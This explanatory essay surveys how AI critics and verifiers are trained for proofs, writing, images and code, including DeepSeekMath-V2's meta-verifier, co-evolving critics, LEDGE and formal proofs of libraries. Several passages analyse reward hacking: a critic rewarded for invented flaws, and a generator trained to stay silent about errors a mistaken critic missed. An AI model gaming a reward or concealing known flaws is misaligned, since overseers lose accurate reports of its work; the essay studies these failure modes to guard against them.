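A proof usually has no final answer to compare with a key, and a right answer can follow from faulty reasoning anyway. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, report that models trained only to reach right final answers often approve proofs with obvious logical flaws. The researchers, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained a critic for proofs written in ordinary mathematical language:

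1. They collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs. An existing DeepSeek model wrote candidate proofs and refined them several times.
2. Mathematicians marked a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error got 0.
3. The critic read each problem and proof without a reference solution, listed any flaws and gave its own mark.
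4. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for marks close to the experts':

reward = 1 − |critic's mark − expert's mark|

Under this scheme, if the experts gave a proof 0, the critic earns the full reward for also giving it 0, even if the flaw it describes does not exist. The experts therefore marked a set of the critic's analyses as well, and the researchers used these marks to train a second critic, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported flaws are real and whether they justify the mark. The researchers then multiplied the first critic's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct mark with an invented reason could earn nothing.

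The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the marks stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier that measured this improvement had also supplied the reward for it, so experts might have found a smaller one.

The trained critic then marks the generator's proofs. The generator also has to assess each proof itself:

reward = 0.76 × proof's mark + 0.24 × accuracy of self-assessment × quality of self-assessment

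Accuracy is 1 minus the distance between the generator's mark for its own proof and the critic's mark, and the quality score comes from meta-verification. If a proof deserves 0, a generator that rates it perfect receives no reward, while one that correctly explains the flaw receives 0.24. Before this training, the generator tended to rate its own proofs correct even when the critic easily found flaws in them.

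This incentive works only when the critic is right. If the critic misses a fatal flaw and scores the proof 1, a generator that also misses the flaw can earn the full reward of 1, while one that reports it and scores itself 0 earns only 0.76. Training would then discourage the generator from reporting an error it had found.

The two models are also closely related, since the generator starts each round from the critic's weights. Only the experts' marks can correct errors that the two models share.

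### Labelling proofs that are hard to check

As the generator improves, its errors become subtler, so the critic needs new examples. At first, people labelled the new proofs using several of the critic's analyses. The researchers then automated the labelling. The critic analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier repeatedly checks every analysis that reports a flaw. If enough confirmed analyses give the proof the lowest mark, that mark becomes its label. If no analysis contains a confirmed flaw, the label is 1. The pipeline discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

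This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues state that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figure.

The procedure can find errors that the critic notices only occasionally. If the critic has a 5% chance of noticing a certain flaw in each analysis, independently of the others, it will notice the flaw at least once in 64 analyses 96% of the time. But if the critic never recognises that kind of flaw, all 64 analyses miss it, the proof receives a label of 1, and the critic trains on the mistake.

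Some of the published results come from the critic itself. On 91 problems written for the study, it rated DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs above those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is weak evidence, because DeepSeekMath-V2 had trained to satisfy that critic and its rivals had not. The competition results are stronger, because mathematicians marked them:

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Points |
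|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (for undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

One model wrote, checked and refined the proofs for the Putnam problems. It started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, and continued until a proof passed all 64 checks or it had completed 16 rounds. It scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant.

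The proofs for all 20 fully solved problems passed every check. On the other four, the model usually identified the real flaws in its own work. Four failures are too few to estimate a false-acceptance rate, but training only to satisfy a mistaken critic's criteria would be unlikely to produce these scores. The study has no comparison model trained without the experts, so it does not show how much they contributed.

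### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

Experts can mark proofs, but most writing has no agreed marking scheme. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to improve a model's judgment of open-ended work by also training it on tasks with checkable answers. Its Kimi K2 model, released in 2025, acts as its own critic on tasks such as research reports, comparing its answers using written rubrics. Meanwhile, it keeps attempting problems in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. According to the model's announcement, these results continuously update the critic so that it stays accurate on the generator's latest output.

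This could work for skills that both kinds of task need, such as noticing a contradiction or a missing step. But a mathematics answer key contains no information about whether a historical claim is true or a story is moving.

Moonshot's results do not show whether updating K2's critic on checkable tasks improved its judgment of open-ended answers. In July 2025, K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on LMSYS Arena, where people choose between answers without knowing which models wrote them. The ranking is outside evidence, but only about the finished model, whose critic had also learned from preference data. Moonshot published no comparison with a version whose critic stayed fixed. A direct test would measure how often the critic agrees with people about open-ended answers before and after an update based only on checkable tasks.

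Moonshot also warns that its rubrics may favour confident answers where caution would be better. Training on tasks with checkable answers is unlikely to correct this, because a right answer earns full credit however confidently the model states it.

*Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) offers better evidence of transfer, though only to new ideas within machine learning, a much smaller step than from mathematics to essays. Its critic predicts whether an idea for a machine-learning program will improve the program's results. The researchers froze the trained critic and used it as the only reward for a model that proposes ideas. The critic judged each idea several times, and the idea earned +1 if most verdicts were "improve" and −1 otherwise. Although nobody ran the proposed experiments during this training, the reward remained useful, most clearly for a task on generating graphs.

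### Learning from what the generator does with a critique

A critique can be accurate and still fail to improve a draft if the generator cannot act on it. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a critic on how its critiques affected a particular generator. Both models were copies of Qwen3-8B, and the tasks were creative writing and research reports.

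For each draft, the critic wrote four critiques, and the generator revised the draft once in response to each. A larger model, gpt-oss-120B, read the draft, critique and revision. It judged whether the critique named a real weakness, whether the generator had followed it, and whether that aspect of the text had improved. The resulting score was the critic's reward. The generator then trained with DPO to prefer successful revisions over the original drafts. In the full method, the two kinds of training alternated for three rounds.

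The generator started at 72.3 points on the WritingBench test. Training on revisions guided by gpt-oss-120B's own critiques raised its score to 75.4, and using the trained critic instead raised it to 76.0. Alternating the training raised it to 76.7. The small critic was slightly more useful than the much larger model that had supplied its rewards. One likely reason is that the larger model, as judge, could see what the generator had done with each critique.

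An experiment without further training of the generator showed that the critiques themselves mattered. The trained critic's critique of a draft raised the score by 2.78 points, compared with 0.97 for a second attempt with no critique and 0.55 for a critique written for a different draft.

The critics' skill transferred only partly between generators. The researchers trained two more critics for other generators, then used each to train Qwen3-8B. The critic trained for Llama-3.2-3B improved Qwen3-8B by 2.3 points and the one trained for Qwen3-4B by 2.8, compared with 3.6 for the critic trained for Qwen3-8B itself.

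This loop had no answer key, so the judge's preferences could have shaped both models. Claude Opus 4.8 rescored 800 of the revisions and chose the same best critique as gpt-oss-120B for 89.5% of prompts. That agreement offers limited reassurance, because models from different companies share many errors. Three students provided a more independent check by blindly comparing responses to 50 writing prompts. The majority preferred the generator trained with the new critic on 42 prompts and the original generator on 3. They also preferred the alternating version to the version trained in one stage, by 36 to 5.

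These preferences are evidence that the writing improved, but weaker evidence that it is true, since human raters had no way to detect GPT-4's invented anecdotes in the essay experiment. For research reports, a model compared the text with reference points from outside the loop. The reports covered 76.1% of those points, up from 71.9%, and contradicted 1.03%, down from 1.15%.

### An object detector as teacher and examiner

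Images allow a more concrete check, because a detector can count the objects in them. *LEDGE* (Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues, 2026) studied loops in which a critic looks at a generated image and writes an instruction for a separate editing model. It used GenEval, a benchmark whose detector checks whether an image has the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

The detector's output also shows why an image failed. If the image should contain four handbags and the detector finds two, the researchers' program writes an instruction to add two. They used such instructions to train the critic, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 1,530 images from prompts outside the benchmark. After training, the critic listed exactly the right corrections for 70.8% of failed images, up from 33.3%.

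They then tested the critic on 2,212 images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator. Without correction, these images scored 42.2 out of 100 on GenEval. The table compares instructions from three sources, all carried out by the same editor. In a small check, one person inspected 40 supposed repairs per method without knowing which method had produced each image.

| Source of instructions | GenEval score | Repairs according to the detector | Sampled repairs confirmed by a person | Estimated net corrections |
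|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained critic | 50.9 | 226 | 80% | 158 |
| Trained critic | 59.4 | 420 | 60% | 234 |
| Detector's own reasons | 64.3 | 512 | 70% | 358 |

The last column multiplies the repairs by the confirmation rate and subtracts the images that editing spoiled. By this estimate, the trained critic's advantage over the untrained one was 3.4% of all images, compared with 9.0% by the detector's count.

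The detector had labelled the training data, selected which version of the critic to keep and scored the result. If it mistook a badly placed object for a well-placed one, the critic could learn the mistake and score well for repeating it. Three quarters of the trained critic's rejected repairs involved positions or the assignment of colours to objects, where it had gained most. But the sample is small, and the difference between 80% and 60% could be due to chance.

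Agarwal and colleagues also rescored the images with models from another benchmark that were not used in the training. The untrained critic's results averaged 53.9 and the trained critic's 61.2, so the improvement also appeared on a second automatic measure. The detector's own reasons scored 61.5, barely above the trained critic, which suggests that some of their original lead over it came from fixes that only the detector recognised.

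The trained critic also helped a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, raising its score from 72.0 to 76.0, while the untrained critic raised it to 74.1. But a better critic cannot fix every image, because even when given the detector's own reasons, the editor failed to repair 61% of the older generator's faulty images and 68% of the newer one's.

### When a model writes the tests

Running a program gives evidence that rereading it cannot. But a test needs an input and an expected output, and if the generator's model chooses both, the test may omit the same unusual case that the program fails to handle. The expected output may also be wrong in the same way as the program's output, and for the same reason.

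Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, measured how much model-written tests miss. They collected 1,840 problems from three programming-contest sites, with an average of about 37 wrong human submissions per problem. Three open models then wrote 50 tests for each problem. Many of the tests were invalid when checked against a correct program. The valid tests often caught less than 60% of the wrong programs, and they caught every wrong program for fewer than 10% of the problems. Programs written by the models passed the models' own tests easily but did worse on the contests' official tests.

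Human mistakes are an imperfect substitute for a generator's mistakes. Ma and colleagues found that models' errors cluster tightly, while people's vary much more. Their other experiment, which used model-written programs, is therefore more relevant to training data. They submitted programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests to the contest site LeetCode, which found errors in 20% of those for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones.

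LiveCodeBench uses a model to help produce test inputs but computes the expected outputs with a known correct program, which removes one source of shared error. On problems from AtCoder, one of the contest sites, using a correct program this way raised the share of problems whose tests caught every wrong program from 11% to 23%. The correct program provides outside information about what should happen, but not about which inputs are worth trying.

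More inputs help only up to a point, because similar inputs tend to catch the same mistakes. If each test has a chance p of exposing an error and the tests' results have correlation ρ, the approximate limit on detection is

maximum detection rate = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ)

If each test has a 10% chance of catching an error (p = 0.1) and the correlation between tests is 0.1 (ρ = 0.1), even unlimited tests catch only about 65% of errors. Halving the correlation raises the limit to 88%. Both limits follow from the formula for effective votes that Kohli applied to panels of judges.

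Ma and colleagues reduced the correlation by using more outside information. Their method, SAGA, shows a model correct and faulty programs written by people and has it design test inputs that would tell them apart. The tests caught 90.6% of wrong programs, but they caught every wrong program for only 32.6% of problems.

Tests can also reject programs that would be useful for training. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) reports that filtering by a language model's judgement worked about as well as filtering by a structured set of tests, and better than a minimal set. The model and the tests kept partly different sets of programs, so a pipeline could use their disagreements to choose programs for closer inspection.

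### A valid proof of the wrong property

A formal proof can cover every input in a defined range, whereas tests cover only the inputs somebody tried. The prover writes each step in a strict logical language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that the steps follow. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that this suits language models because, although a model may invent nonsense, the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is itself a small, verified program, so it almost never accepts an invalid proof.

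Cost was long the main obstacle to formal software verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches software for bugs by feeding it many unusual inputs. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026). While writing the proofs, it found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

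The proof checker has none of Claude's habits, so it is about as unlikely to share Claude's blind spots as a critic can be. A plausible explanation or an elegant style could not get a proof accepted, and a gap in Claude's understanding would usually make the proof fail.

However, the checker verifies only the property it is given. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that a program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a condition that the programmer wrote into the code), when it starts from one of 239 entry points and receives an input under 64 megabytes. The proofs assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

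An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy this property, and so would a login function that accepted every password. The file-type function described earlier could pass attackers' commands to the shell and still exit normally. Code outside the chosen entry points may also contain flaws that the proofs don't address.

A no-crash property needs little interpretation, so it is a good target for proof. For more ambitious properties, someone has to translate a requirement into logic. If a model does the translation and misinterprets the requirement, it can write a program and a specification that contain the same mistake, then produce a valid proof that they match. The shared blind spot is now in the specification instead of the judgement of the program, so the specification needs a separate check, either by a person or against known examples.

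### Which errors can a check reveal?

A critic can learn from outside evidence that has nothing to do with correctness. Wang (2026), in *TraceForge*, trained a critic to distinguish real reasoning by Qwen models from imitations. On a scale from 0 to 1, a separate judge rated the authenticity of the real reasoning 0.66 and that of the imitations chosen by the critic 0.82. The imitations' higher score shows how well the critic had learned what looks typical, but it does not measure whether the reasoning was valid. An earlier, smaller critic had learned shortcuts that worked on the test pairs but gave the generator nothing useful to learn from.

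A check should be judged by which errors it can reveal that the generator's own knowledge cannot. Suppose a model has learned incorrectly that a tax allowance applies to each household instead of each person, and it writes a tax calculator. A second copy of the model will probably approve the program. Tests written by the model will treat the wrong amounts as correct, and a proof that the program never crashes will succeed. Worked examples published by the tax authority would expose the error, provided that at least one includes a household with two taxpayers.

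Developers can measure this by testing a new check on errors that the generator's own critic has already accepted. In the first section's example, the critic accepted 12 of 240 arithmetic slips and 48 of 60 misreadings of a rule, so 60 errors would enter the dataset. A new check that catches 80% of slips but no misreadings would remove about 10 of those 60. One that catches every misreading but no slips would remove 48, even though it would catch only 20% of the errors across all the wrong drafts, compared with 64% for the first check.
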